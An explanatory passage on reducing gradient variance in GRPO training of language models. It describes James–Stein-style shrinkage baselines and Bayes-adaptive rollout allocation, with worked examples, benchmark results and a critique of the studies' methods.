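Shrinkage removes a third of the error in the prompts' own averages. In general it removes the fraction 1 − ρₖ, so it helps most when samples are few. If the developer can tell easy and hard sets of prompts apart, they should shrink each prompt's average toward the mean of its own set.

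Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, use this idea for the baseline in training. Their basic formula is

b = (1 − λ) × (prompt average) + λ × (batch average), with λ = v / (s + v)

where v is the average chance variance of the prompt averages and s is the variance of the true success rates in the batch. The weight 1 − λ on the prompt's own average is therefore its reliability.

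The method used in training leaves each output out of its prompt average so that the output's own reward doesn't affect its baseline. For the same reason, it leaves the whole prompt out of the batch average and out of the data used to estimate λ. With 64 evenly spread prompts and four outputs each, the best λ is about 0.39. The table shows the resulting advantages when the batch average is 0.5.

| Output | Baseline from the other three outputs | Shrinkage baseline |
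|---|---|---|
| Failure, all four fail | 0 | −0.20 |
| Success, the other three fail | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Failure, one of the others succeeds | −0.33 | −0.40 |
| Success, all four succeed | 0 | 0.20 |

With shrinkage, a group produces an update even when all its outputs earn the same reward, and the expected update for each prompt still equals the true gradient.

The version Zeng and colleagues ran shrinks less than it should under their theorem. It estimates s from the spread of the observed prompt averages, which includes chance as well as true differences, so s comes out too large. In the example, λ would be about 0.25 instead of 0.39. This loses some precision but doesn't bias the update.

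The main comparison is with a baseline that uses only the prompt's other outputs. Shrinkage lowered the variance of the gradient by 11 to 67 per cent in four experiments. Accuracy rose by a relative 2.3 to 5.5 per cent on mathematics and 4.8 to 15.2 per cent on logic puzzles.

They also compared shrinkage with five other baselines by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, with five seeds for each setting.

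| Outputs per prompt in training | Best of the five other baselines (%) | Shrinkage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.82 | 55.22 |
| 4 | 56.47 | 57.33 |
| 8 | 58.31 | 58.93 |

Each lead is less than a point and could be partly chance. But if all six baselines were equally good, shrinkage would come first in all three settings only 1 time in 216. The estimated λ also fell as the number of outputs per prompt rose, as the formula predicts.

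### Sampling some prompts more than others

A training program can also decide during sampling which prompts need more outputs. Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct needed at least eight attempts to get its first right answer on more than 28 per cent of the MATH training questions, while it solved many others at once. Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, propose a method called AdaRoll-GRPO that divides a fixed number of outputs unevenly between questions:

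1. Each question in a batch starts with the even spread, Beta(1, 1), as the distribution of its success rate.
2. The program draws an output for one question and updates that question's distribution.
3. A table calculated before training gives the best question to sample next, considering all the results so far and the number of outputs left.
4. The program repeats this until it has used the same total number of outputs as ordinary GRPO.

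The table is meant to maximize the smallest reward variance of any question in the batch. In one example with four questions and 16 outputs, two questions produce both right and wrong answers after two outputs each. The program then allocates the other 12 outputs to the two questions whose outputs have all earned the same reward. The table grows very quickly with the number of questions, so the method suits only small batches or groups within a batch.

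Adaptive sampling improved accuracy in all 42 comparisons, which covered four models, up to four datasets and three versions of GRPO. For Llama 3.1-8B with ordinary GRPO, accuracy on MATH rose from 42.6 to 48.6 per cent. The smallest gain was 0.15 points, for Qwen2-Math-1.5B on GSM8K. Gains tended to be larger on datasets where difficulty varied more.

Moradi Kalarde and colleagues may have inflated their results slightly by selecting on a noisy score. They tried six goals for the table, chose one partly because it had the best test accuracy in 6 of 14 cases, and then used the same test results to compare it with ordinary GRPO. This choice can't explain the whole gain on MATH, because all six goals gave Llama 3.1-8B an accuracy of at least 44.0 per cent.

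As with other changes to GRPO, part of the improvement may come from giving hard prompts more weight.

Adaptive sampling can mislead a developer who also uses its results to measure difficulty. If a program draws outputs until the first success, a prompt with a true success rate of 0.1 has an average observed rate of about 0.26, because the program always stops on a success. Drawing a predetermined number of fresh samples avoids this error.
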